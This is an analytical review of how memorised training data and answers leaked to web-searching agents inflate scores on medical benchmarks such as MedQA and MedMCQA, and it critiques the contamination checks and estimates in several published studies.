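Most drugs have a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and one or more brand names, such as Advil. A question should have the same answer whichever name it uses. The team took pairs of names from RxNorm, a US government database, and had experts choose one brand name for each generic name. A program then swapped the names in MedQA and MedMCQA, and two physicians removed questions that the change had made wrong or ambiguous. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Nearly all the swaps replaced a generic name with a brand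 name, because exam questions seldom use brand names.

Accuracy fell by 4% on average, with drops ranging from 1% to 10%. Llama-3-70B, then one of the best open models, went from 76.6% to 69.7%. All the open models with at least 7 billion parameters lost accuracy, and commercial models generally lost less. Yet when asked directly which brand matched which generic, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on remembered text instead of reasoning.

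To find out where the models might have read the questions, researchers searched Dolma, an open corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens, for eight-word sequences from those questions. They report that Dolma contains 99.21% of MedQA's test questions and 34.13% of the MedMCQA questions used for scoring.

These figures don't fit the memorisation account very well. If models had memorised the questions and the new names disrupted their recall, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, which is more heavily contaminated, but they fell more on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues think the heavier contamination likely explains MedQA's smaller drop, presumably because a model that has memorised a question thoroughly can still recognise it with one name changed. They point to OLMo, which was trained only on Dolma. Its score didn't fall on MedQA but fell from 40.9% to 37.9% on MedMCQA. But OLMo scored 31.2% on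 MedQA, only six points above blind guessing, so its score had little room to fall. A model that had memorised nearly the whole test would also have scored far higher.

The 99% figure is also doubtful as a measure of copying. The paper's main text doesn't say how many of a question's eight-word runs had to match. If one was enough, a long MedQA case could match on its opening line alone, whereas many MedMCQA questions are barely long enough to contain one run. Google's stricter rule reversed the order of the two benchmarks, matching 0.9% of MedQA and 21% of MedMCQA. That rule matches short questions more easily, since a whole ten-word question can easily appear somewhere on the web. The choice of rule may therefore determine which benchmark looks more contaminated.

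A different explanation for the drop has since gained support. Many generic names reveal the type of drug: those ending in "-olol" are beta blockers, and those ending in "-pril" lower blood pressure by blocking a particular enzyme. Replacing propranolol with Inderal removes that clue. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3, a later model in the same family as OLMo. For 51–59% of the drugs tested, the model showed little sign of knowing anything specific, and for another 12–18% it seemed to be working from parts of the name. Such a model would lose marks on RABBITS even if it had never seen the questions. The swap shows that accuracy depends on wording, but not whether the model had memorised the questions or was using clues in the names.

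Dolma is now an old corpus. Xu and colleagues have since made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three collections of web pages from January to March 2025. They searched this text for entries from 24 widely used benchmarks and found appreciable contamination in 12. SQuAD, a general reading-comprehension test, was the worst affected, with up to 40% of its entries contaminated. Their search tool has a public web page and a programming interface, so someone building a medical test can look up candidate questions before including them.

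### What developers publish now

Developers of medical models now often include a contamination check in an appendix. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports three such checks for a model that looks up evidence before it answers.

They first compared their fine-tuning examples with the test questions by eight-word runs, and found overlaps of 0.12% for MedQA, 0.08% for MedMCQA, 0.24% for PubMedQA and 0.18% for the medical part of MMLU. They don't say what these are percentages of. The figures can't all be shares of questions, because 0.24% of PubMedQA's 500 questions is 1.2 questions. If they are shares of runs, as seems likely, 0.24% could mean a few stock phrases spread over many questions, or one question copied whole. The 0.24% also can't be compared with the 99% for Dolma, although both searches used eight-word runs.

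The team next looked for training and test texts with similar meanings. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They inspected all 12 pairs whose similarity was above 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Eight pairs shared only generic phrasing, such as "A 45-year-old male presents with". Removing the training texts in the other four pairs didn't change the results.

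Finally, after the team had finished collecting data, physicians wrote 100 new questions based on 2025 guideline updates. The model scored 73.0% on these, compared with an average of 75.1% on the four benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Cai conclude that this rules out memorisation having inflated the benchmark scores, but 100 questions are too few to rule it out, because the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Nobody checked whether the new questions were as hard as the old ones, either.

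The new questions are still the most informative of the three checks. The two text comparisons cover only the fine-tuning examples. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already been trained on a vast amount of text that the team did not search. Both comparisons would have missed any benchmark questions in that text, but those questions could have raised the benchmark scores relative to the score on new questions.

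*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful accuracy comparison, because it includes models that were not trained on the searched data. The researchers built two small medical models and searched the models' training corpus for test questions. They found 157 of the 14,223 they looked for, including 125 from the medical part of MMLU (11.5% of that part). A likely source is a public collection of synthetic questions that they had used as raw material, some of it organised under MMLU's subject names. They then rescored every model without the matched questions.

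| Model | Trained on the searched corpus? | Medical MMLU, all questions | Matched questions removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | Yes | 89.70% | 88.59% | −1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, from which it was built | No | 85.92% | 84.31% | −1.61 |
| MedGemma-27B | No | 90.48% | 89.70% | −0.78 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | No | 67.69% | 64.78% | −2.91 |

MedPsy-4B's loss of about a point in the top row does not show that contamination raised its score, because Qwen3-4B lost more and was never trained on that corpus. Either the matched questions are easier than the rest, or they are so common on the web that all these models were trained on them from other sources. A comparison of matched and unmatched questions therefore needs a control model, which the Med-PaLM 2 paper did not include.

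Other developers search for test questions before training so that they can remove them. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter for biomedical papers that drops any text that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question, its context or its answer. Checking the context lets the filter catch the abstracts used to build PubMedQA.

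### One dataset inside another

A developer who uses only public training splits can still train on test questions, because medical datasets borrow from the same sources and from each other. Vitabile and colleagues found questions from MedQA's training split in the test set of MedXpertQA, and questions from MedMCQA's training split in the test set of AfriMedQA, a collection of African medical exam questions. A model fine-tuned on MedQA's training split has therefore already seen part of the MedXpertQA test, which people use as a harder alternative to MedQA.

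Duplicates can also arise when benchmarks are packaged into collections. MedBullets has no training questions of its own, but a later collection, MedicalAgentsBench, includes a training file of 10,178 questions for it. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, note that this file is a copy of MedQA's. The collection's total of 141,735 training questions includes those 10,178 twice. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the "MedBullets" file and then tests it on MedQA, expecting an independent check, is using MedQA for both.

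Exact copies are easy to find. A program normalises each question, computes a short code from it (a hash), and lists the codes that occur in more than one file. This takes minutes and is worth doing for every pair of datasets before training or scoring. Finding near-copies requires comparing runs of words, which is slower.

### What a text search gets wrong

A search for shared words misses paraphrases, as does the character matching used to remove duplicates. If a revision site rewrites the question about the swollen toe as "Which medicines are unsafe for a middle-aged man with gout?", the search finds no matching run of words, although a model could learn the answer from the rewritten question. Comparing embeddings helps find paraphrases, but it also picks up unrelated questions about the same disease.

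*MedLLM* (2026) considers whether benchmark answers can leak into training data without the questions. Its training text came from a selection process that favoured passages similar to the benchmarks, which made such leakage possible. The developers found no exact copies, and they argue from the scores that no answers leaked in either. The model stayed close to the lowest possible scores on MedQA and MedMCQA, even though both had guided the selection, and improved mainly on PubMedQA, where the abstract is supplied with the question. This is some evidence against leakage, but the model has under a billion parameters and may have been too small to retain any answers in its training text.

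A search for a test's English wording will find almost nothing if the training data contains the test in translation. Molavi and colleagues translated ten English test sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, into Swedish and released the result. Each question keeps its recorded answer and the original order of its options. A developer who collects Swedish text could take in all ten tests. To find them, the developer can also search for known translations or use an embedding model that works across languages.

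Stock phrases cause the opposite error, false matches. The MedAgent-R1 check produced eight generic pairs, and *MedLLM* reports 22 false matches among roughly 1.2 million passages, even though a match required a run of 20 words. All 22 were standard biomedical phrasing. Numbers this small are easy to check by hand, and a published contamination rate is more credible if somebody has read at least a sample of the matches.

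A search may also find a question without its answer. Reading an unanswered question probably helps a model much less, so counting these cases together with full copies makes contamination look common and harmless. The Med-PaLM 2 paper acknowledges that counting only questions found with their answers would have lowered the overlap and perhaps widened the accuracy gap. Google's team couldn't reliably separate the two kinds because websites present answers in so many ways. When Xu and colleagues searched for questions from general benchmarks, a large majority of those they found came with the correct answer.

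The largest obstacle to these searches is that most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to trust the company's own search or use a public corpus as a stand-in. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge using Dolma as a stand-in for most of the models they tested. But a company's data may differ from Dolma, so searching Dolma can't show whether the company collected a particular question. Outsiders can also test the model itself for signs of memorisation without access to its training data, though Google's team warned that such tests don't measure contamination conclusively.

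## Testing a closed model for memorised questions

If a model finishes a benchmark question word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that question. Some tests for memorisation use the probability that a model assigns to each word of a text. Many closed models don't provide these probabilities, but other tests need only the model's written replies.

### Finishing half a question

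The simplest test is to give a model half a question and see whether it can write the rest. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, devised a version called MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector), because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data. It has four steps:

1. Cut the question in half and give the model the first half.
2. Let the model write as much text as the second half contains, always choosing the likeliest next word.
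3. Compare the result with the real second half by Levenshtein distance, the count of character edits that Pal and colleagues used to find duplicates in MedMCQA.
4. Count the question as a near-exact match if fewer than 5% of the characters differ, and report the share of questions that match.

Suppose a tester gives a model the opening of a test question, "A 45-year-old man comes to the physician because of a", and the model continues with the exact original ending, "painful, swollen big toe. Which drug should he avoid?" Thousands of other complaints could have followed, so memorisation is the only likely explanation. If the model instead writes "persistent cough", it may never have seen the question, or it may have seen it in training and retained only the medical fact.

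Nori and colleagues ran MELD on official practice material for the US licensing examination, using the 2,173 questions in the Self Assessments and the 376 in the Sample Exam. GPT-4's output didn't reach 50% overlap with any question. On SQuAD 2.0, a version of the general reading-comprehension test, its output reached 99% overlap 17% of the time, which shows that the method can detect memorised text in this model.

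Nori and colleagues also scored GPT-4 on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MMLU, but among medical sets they report MELD results only for the two official ones, so these results can't show whether GPT-4 memorised questions from the other four. They also argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on the official questions because these are behind a paywall. The Self Assessments are paywalled, and Nori and colleagues bought them, but they downloaded the Sample Exam as free PDFs from the examination's own website. GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both sets, which is weak evidence that free availability made little difference.

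Nori and colleagues describe MELD as having "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that a match is good evidence of memorisation, but nobody knows how many memorised questions the test misses. The SQuAD figure suggests that it misses many. SQuAD is so widely copied that GPT-4 probably trained on most of it, yet more than four-fifths of the items produced no near-perfect match.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a newer completion test on twelve current models, with 180 questions of at least 30 words from MedQA, MedBullets and MedMCQA. Each model completed every question under two prompts. One named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, while the other described the text only as a medical examination question. A model that has memorised a dataset should do better when the prompt names it.

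They scored the completions with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order and gives identical texts 100. The average was 22.4 with the dataset's name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were near-verbatim with the name, and 4 of 2,160 without it. The unnamed prompt is a useful control for the overlap that stock phrases and good guesses produce. But the test had no equivalent of SQuAD, so its sensitivity is unknown. Some chat models may also avoid reciting long passages they could reproduce.

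A completion test will detect almost no memorisation if the texts have been reworded since the model saw them. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them containing a factual error for models to find. He and colleagues gave nine models the first half of each text, and all nine scored below 14.4 on the same 100-point scale. They take this as support for their claim that the models had largely not seen the texts. However, they had used language models to paraphrase every text when building the benchmark, so a model that had memorised an original would still have failed to produce the new wording. The texts' origin is better evidence for the claim, since they came from a company's unpublished material.

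### Supplying a hidden option

In an option-guessing test, the model sees a question with one wrong option hidden and has to supply the missing text. The test hides a wrong option because a knowledgeable model could work out the right answer, but would find it much harder to work out which wrong drug the examiner chose. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which GPT-4 recovered the hidden option exactly for 57% of the MMLU questions tested, though this figure isn't specific to MMLU's medical subjects.

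However, some wrong options are easy to guess. If three of the options are type I, type II and type III hypersensitivity, the fourth is almost certainly type IV. A tester should drop such questions and also run the test on newly written questions to measure how often the model guesses correctly without having seen them.

In a related test, called DCQ, a model has to pick out a question's original wording from among reworded copies. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six models, using 200 questions from each of three years (2015, 2020 and 2026) of the Polish final examinations for doctors and dentists. For Llama-3.3-70B, the test put contamination at 17.5–18% for 2015 and 13.5–18% for 2026. Meta released that model in December 2024, so it can't have trained on a 2026 examination. Unless the examiners reused old questions,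 the 2026 figure consists of false positives.

Lasik and colleagues expected a lower figure for 2026 if the older examinations had leaked. The figure was not lower, so they conclude that contamination was limited. Their result also means that a DCQ score of 15% is not evidence of contamination by itself, and a tester needs to compare it with the score on unseen questions.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

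A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. So if contamination inflates its score, the model should do better on older questions than on newer ones of the same difficulty. The tester needs a date for every question and enough questions from before and after the training cutoff.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses a permutation test to compare how well models diagnosed published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases from before and after each model's cutoff. The test shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one.

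Cutoff comparisons can detect exposure when the effect is large. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasting, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were settled before their training cutoff than on those settled afterwards. The effect is easy to detect in forecasting because the training data can include news reports of the outcome. In medicine, a model can learn which drugs to avoid in gout from thousands of other texts, so training on the test question itself should add less to its accuracy.

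#### Fourteen years of Iranian examinations

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) checked for contamination by plotting accuracy by exam year. Its 20,785 questions come from Iranian medical examinations held between 2011 and 2024. Accuracy on the 2023 and 2024 questions, which are newer than most of the models' training cutoffs, was about as high as on the older ones. The paper concludes that the models had probably not trained on the dataset.

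The year-by-year results only weakly support that conclusion. Accuracy dipped in 2020 and 2021, and Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues suggest that examiners set harder exams during the pandemic. If difficulty can change that much, an easier exam in 2023 could hide a loss of a few points from unfamiliar questions. The argument also applies only to "most of the models". GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest, came out in 2025 and may have trained on material from every year in the dataset.

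Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues also searched the web for the exact text of fewer than 50 questions and found few matches. That sample is too small to rule out substantial leakage. Even if they had searched for 50 questions and found none, the true share online could have been about 6%, or some 1,200 questions. They describe the source as hard to crawl, but they also write in their ethics statement that the exam papers are publicly released after each examination and have circulated in commercial study materials for over a decade.

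#### A Spanish examination held after the models' release

The best recent comparison uses the MIR, the exam that Spanish doctors take for specialist training posts. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models released in 2025. They compared the models' accuracy on 1,358 questions from the 2018 to 2024 exams with their accuracy on 194 questions from the 2025 exam, which candidates took on 24 January 2026.

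| Model | 2018–2024 examinations | 2025 examination | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 76.8% | +1.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 77.8% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 78.9% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 65.5% | +3.9 |

All four models did slightly better on the questions they can't have seen, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Their average confidence was also nearly the same on old and new questions. But with only 194 new questions, the margin of error on each difference is 6 or 7 points. Even if the new examination was as hard as the old ones, Gemma-3-27B's scores on the old ones could still be inflated by up to about 5 points.

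The examinations may not have been equally hard, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish an easier examination from less memorised questions using only one examination. Their data suggest how much difficulty can vary. They estimate that a net MIR score of 130.7 (right answers minus a third of the wrong ones) would have put a candidate at about rank 3,029 in 2023 but rank 626 in 2024. The 2024 estimate is rough and probably too favourable, but a harder examination that year probably explains part of the gap.

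Researchers could therefore use candidates' results to correct for difficulty. If human candidates and a model both scored 4 points higher on a new paper, an easier paper would be enough to explain the model's rise. Nobody had published candidates' scores for the 2025 examination when Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues wrote, so they couldn't make this correction.

#### Choosing the dividing date

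Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues chose questions newer than the models' release dates, which is safer than relying on published cutoffs. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model in two stages, and that the published cutoff typically describes the data for the first. They can use newer data in the second stage, when they refine the model's behaviour. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) took place between those dates, in July 2025, so the model could have trained on its problems.

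Splitting questions by release date leaves fewer new ones to test on, and the newest models have the fewest. *ORQA* (2026), which tests professional knowledge in several occupations, compares each model's scores on questions from sources dated before and after its cutoff. Fourteen of the fifteen models did at least as well on the newer questions. But GPT-5.4 had just three newer questions, so it could only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on them. Benchmark builders have to keep adding new, dated questions to test future models this way.

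A model can score lower on new questions without having memorised the old ones, because some new medical questions depend on guidelines published after its training cutoff. Testers should set aside questions whose answers changed after the cutoff before attributing the drop to contamination.

### Reconstructing a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a more demanding test, in which the model sees only the answer options and has to write the question. It was part of a larger study of fourteen models and 3,076 questions: 1,273 from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, 500 from PubMedQA and 303 from MedBullets. They chose a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers, then added two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The study had three settings:

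- **Multiple choice.** The model sees the question and the options.
- **Free answer.** The model sees the question without the options.
- **Reconstruction.** The model sees the options without the question.

The reconstruction experiment excluded PubMedQA and used the other 2,576 questions, because "yes, no, maybe" gives no clue to the question. The prompt included the type of examination but not the topic, and specified a minimal question with no invented patient details. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the reconstructed question tested the same knowledge as the original.

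Of the twelve models in the main analysis, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions (26.8%), followed by GPT-5.6 Luna (25.9%). Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed the fewest (9.3%). Models that reconstructed more questions also tended to have higher multiple-choice accuracy, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the rest.

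#### Memory or a good guess?

The best models may have memorised a quarter of the questions, or they may have inferred some of them from the answer options, which often reveal what a question is about. For example, a doctor who saw only "synchronised electrical cardioversion, intravenous adenosine, oral warfarin, emergency coronary angiography" would think of a heart-rhythm problem, and could reasonably guess the question "What is the next step for a stable patient with a fast, regular, narrow-complex tachycardia?" That question tests the same knowledge as the invented one about the woman with palpitations.

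The options alone can reveal the answer. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the options from PersianMedQA without the questions, and it chose the right one 35.6% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. It did best on medical ethics (46.8%), where an option that mentions informed consent is usually a safe choice.

Most of the successful reconstructions look like good guesses. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 120 of them in two independent runs. In both runs, it rated 107 as something a model could infer from the options and standard textbook associations, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, such as an unusual laboratory value. The lack of such details is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems, because the reconstruction prompt told the models not to invent patient details, which would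 also discourage them from including remembered ones.

#### The missing control

Nananukul and Kejriwal's "negative control with newly written questions" tested the judge. It did not measure how many unseen questions a model can reconstruct. For each of 120 benchmark questions, a model outside the study wrote a full paraphrase, a short restatement and a short question about a different fact. The judge should accept the first two and reject the third.

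The judge accepted 119 of the 120 full paraphrases and rejected all 156 reconstructions that the researchers had paired with randomly chosen answers. It was less accurate on harder pairs, including short restatements and similar questions about other facts, but it was more likely to reject a true match than to accept a false one. The judge is therefore unlikely to have inflated the reconstruction rates by accepting false matches.

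But the models never had to reconstruct questions they couldn't have seen. To find out how much of the 26.8% is guessing, a tester could ask clinicians to write a few hundred questions in the same style after the models' release, then show the models only the options. If Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed about 25% of these too, guessing would explain almost all of its benchmark result. If it reconstructed 5%, memory would be a much better explanation. Without this control, a tester can't convert the reconstruction rate into a contamination rate.

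#### Why reconstructed questions get higher scores

The correlation of 0.87 is consistent with both explanations. A model that has memorised many questions should do well on both tasks, but so should one that knows more medicine and is better at inferring a question from its options.

The 7.4-point gap in accuracy has a similar problem, because a question about a well-known fact is easier to answer and its options are easier to trace back to that fact. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked for this in their supplement by comparing different models' results on the same question. Models that could reconstruct the question had 1.07 times the odds of answering it correctly compared with models that could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .43). Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between questions. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because if all twelve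 models had memorised a question and answered it correctly, the comparison would show no difference between them.

The gap grew to 14.5 points when the models had to answer without the options (62.9% against 48.4%). In both settings, however, the odds of a right answer were about 1.8 times as high for reconstructed questions. The apparent doubling depends on measuring the gap in percentage points, and accuracy near 50% leaves more room for a gap than accuracy above 80%, so the larger gap may not mean that familiarity helps more without options.

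Another of their comparisons seems to count against memorisation, but question difficulty may explain the result. When only the larger of a provider's two models answered a question correctly, that model was less likely than usual to have reconstructed it, by 6.5 points on average. The smaller model failed these questions, so they are harder on the whole, and harder questions are probably also more difficult to reconstruct.

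### How much memorisation could be adding to scores

One pessimistic way to estimate the inflation is to assume that a model does better on the questions it could reconstruct only because it has memorised them, and that it would otherwise score the same on them as on the rest. The inflation is then the model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on the questions it couldn't reconstruct.

| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy, all 2,576 questions | Accuracy, questions not reconstructed | Possible inflation (points) |
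|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 89.8% | 88.6% | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.3% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 77.4% | 75.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 62.8% | 61.6% | 1.2 |

Across all twelve models, the result ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 points. The true effect of memorising these questions is probably smaller, because they are also easier, which explains some of the difference. But a model may also have memorised questions that it can't reconstruct. For example, it might recognise a long case from its opening line but be unable to reproduce it from four drug names. The calculation leaves out any inflation from such questions, so the total inflation could be higher than the calculated figure.

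The other evidence also points to a small effect. Google's search of its own training data implied that contamination inflated Med-PaLM 2's score on MedMCQA by about 1 point, and the four models tested on the Spanish examination did no worse on new questions. These results support an estimate of zero to 2 points for a typical model on the older benchmarks. They don't rule out inflation of 5 points for a particular model, as the margin of error for Gemma-3-27B shows.

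Inflation of 2 points couldn't explain how models went from about 60% on MedQA in 2022 to almost 95% in 2026, but it could easily change the order of the leading models, whose scores often differ by less than a point. The estimate also assumes that developers collected the questions by accident. Deliberately fine-tuning a model on a test split could raise its score much further, and none of the models in these studies can be used to estimate by how much.

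## When a model with web access finds the answers during the test

Searches of training data and tests for memorisation can't detect a leak that happens during the test, because they only cover what a model took in before its training ended. Suppose a model's training ends in January, clinicians write a new question in March, and someone posts it with its answer on a study site in April. The model can't have memorised the question, but if it is tested in May with a search tool, it can look up the answer. Because the leak depends on what is on the web that day, the same model may score higher a month later.

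Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three general benchmarks. A search agent is a model that chooses its own queries and pages over many steps. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. When they blocked Hugging Face and repeated the contaminated questions from all three benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so the drop can't be due to differences in difficulty between leaked and other questions.

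Medical questions also circulate on revision sites, flashcards and forums, which a check for Hugging Face addresses would miss. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks there too.

### One search, from query to copied answer

One of their examples is a MedQA question that they gave to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba whose search record is open to inspection. The leak happened in four steps:

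1. The agent reasoned about the question and sent a query to a search engine.
2. The search engine returned a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts.
3. The agent opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that gave the answer to the question.
4. The agent abandoned its earlier reasoning and adopted the answer from the page.

An agent can find a test question without looking for it. If its search query repeats the details of a case, the query may match a page containing that case more closely than a textbook chapter on the disease.

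Copying an answer doesn't always work at first, because a website may list the options in a different order, so its answer B could be the test's answer D. Wang and colleagues report that the agent in the Chegg case corrected itself after further reasoning.

### Three grades of leak

A page with a benchmark's name in its address may reveal nothing useful, so Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of leak.

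| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark or a question site | A list of address patterns |
| Question-context leakage | The question's text or source, without the answer | The longest run of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its answer | A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

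The first grade is a weak signal because its address patterns include not just the names of benchmarks and study sites but also the words "test", "quiz" and "question", so a page about liver function tests could count as a leak. The paper gives no cut-off for how much shared text the second grade requires.

Under its instructions, the judge can assign the third grade only if the page contains long verbatim passages from the question, paired with the recorded answer. A similar case with a different patient age doesn't count, nor does a guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

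Human reviewers checked the judge's decisions on two benchmarks. On MedQA they reviewed only the cases it had flagged and confirmed 37 of 39 (94.87%), so the number of leaks it missed is unknown. On MedBullets they labelled the first 160 questions themselves, and the judge found 83.3% of the real leaks with no false positives. But it flagged only ten steps in the whole MedBullets set, so the 83.3% is based on at most twelve leaks. The method could also miss an answer on a site that isn't on the list of address patterns, because the researchers treat the second and third grades as following from the first.

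### What leaked on six medical sets

The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research on six question sets. Wang and colleagues dropped the shorter half of the questions from MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU because they thought those were more likely to test simple recall. The HLE set contains 149 checked biology and chemistry questions.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Answer retrieved | Correct after retrieval | Score without search | Score with search |
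|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 481 of 507 | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 41 of 42 | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedBullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 8 of 9 | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 33 of 34 | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 3 of 3 | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 17 of 23 | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA leaked far more than MedQA, partly because the agent took more steps per question (15.9 on average, compared with 6.6) and partly because each step was about five times as likely to turn up an answer. Google's search of Med-PaLM 2's training data had also found more overlap with MedMCQA, but possibly only because short questions were easier to match under its rule. The new result uses the longer MedMCQA questions and requires the answer to appear too, so it is better evidence that MedMCQA is more widely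 copied.

The agent still got 6 of 23 MedXpertQA questions wrong after finding an answer. This contradicts the paper's claim that the agent was more than 95% accurate in such cases, however hard the benchmark, though the claim is roughly true of the three oldest sets. MedXpertQA has ten options per question, which may make it harder to match a copied answer to the right letter.

In the step-by-step figures for MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct 7.7% of the time at the step where it found the leak and 89.7% of the time at the next step. Much of this jump may come from the agent giving its first answer rather than replacing a wrong one, because the researchers counted a step with no answer as wrong, and an agent in the middle of a search often hasn't given one.

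### Sixty leaks and a gain of two points

Wang and colleagues also ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. They matched each question against the pages the agents had visited, then checked by hand whether a page gave the answer.

| Agent | Questions with a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 97% | 99% |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 92% | 93% |
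| Valyu Deep Research | 0 | Not available | 87% |

Gemini visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions, but search raised its score by only two points. It had already answered 97 correctly without search, so even a complete answer key could have added only three points. At least 57 of the 60 questions with leaked answers were among those 97. The two-point gain could also be due to chance.

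The 99% is unreliable even though the gain is small, because the agent saw the answers to 60 questions and we can't tell from its score whether it would have solved them unaided. The 97% is more informative, though it may include questions memorised in training. A weaker model with the same search tool could gain far more from the same 60 pages.

The leakage rate depends heavily on the search tool. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) used GPT-4o's web search on all 1,273 MedQA test questions for *CLEAR*, a system that weighs evidence from several sources. They checked every search record by hand and found no copies of the questions. When o3-mini answered from the web results alone, its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.8%. Published leakage rates for MedQA range from 0% to 60%, so a rate measured with one agent can't be used to correct another agent's score.

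### How much leaks add to a score

Wang and colleagues report inflation of "up to 4%" in their abstract, but in the text they apply that figure only to the HLE subset. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) minus its score on the 77 with no suspicious address in the search results (20.8%). If that is the source, the estimate is poor, because only three answers leaked, and three questions out of 149 account for only two percentage points. The same subtraction gives a negative result for MedQA and MedMCQA, where the agent did better on questions with no suspicious address.

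The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, which is unlikely. An agent may search more on hard questions, and each extra search is another chance to find a suspicious page. This would explain why it scored 88.0% on the flagged MedQA questions and 92.8% on the rest. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since the most widely copied questions could be easy classics.

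Another approach is to drop only the questions whose answers leaked. This lowers the MedMCQA score by about 2.5 points, the HLE score by 1.5 and the other four by less than half a point. It assumes that, without the leak, the agent would have done as well on the dropped questions as on the others. If it had done only as well on them as it does on MedMCQA without search, the leaks would have added about 5.5 points to its MedMCQA score, more than a third of the 15 points that search appeared to add. So the leaks probably inflated this agent's score by under a point on MedQA but by perhaps 2 to 6 points on MedMCQA, and by more if the leaked questions were unusually hard.

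The best way to narrow such a range is to block the leaked pages and repeat the affected questions, as Han and colleagues did. Anthropic reports doing this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A check had flagged 11 answers as leaked, and 8 were still correct after the leaks were removed, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 remained correct. Marking every leaked answer as wrong would have lowered both scores too much.

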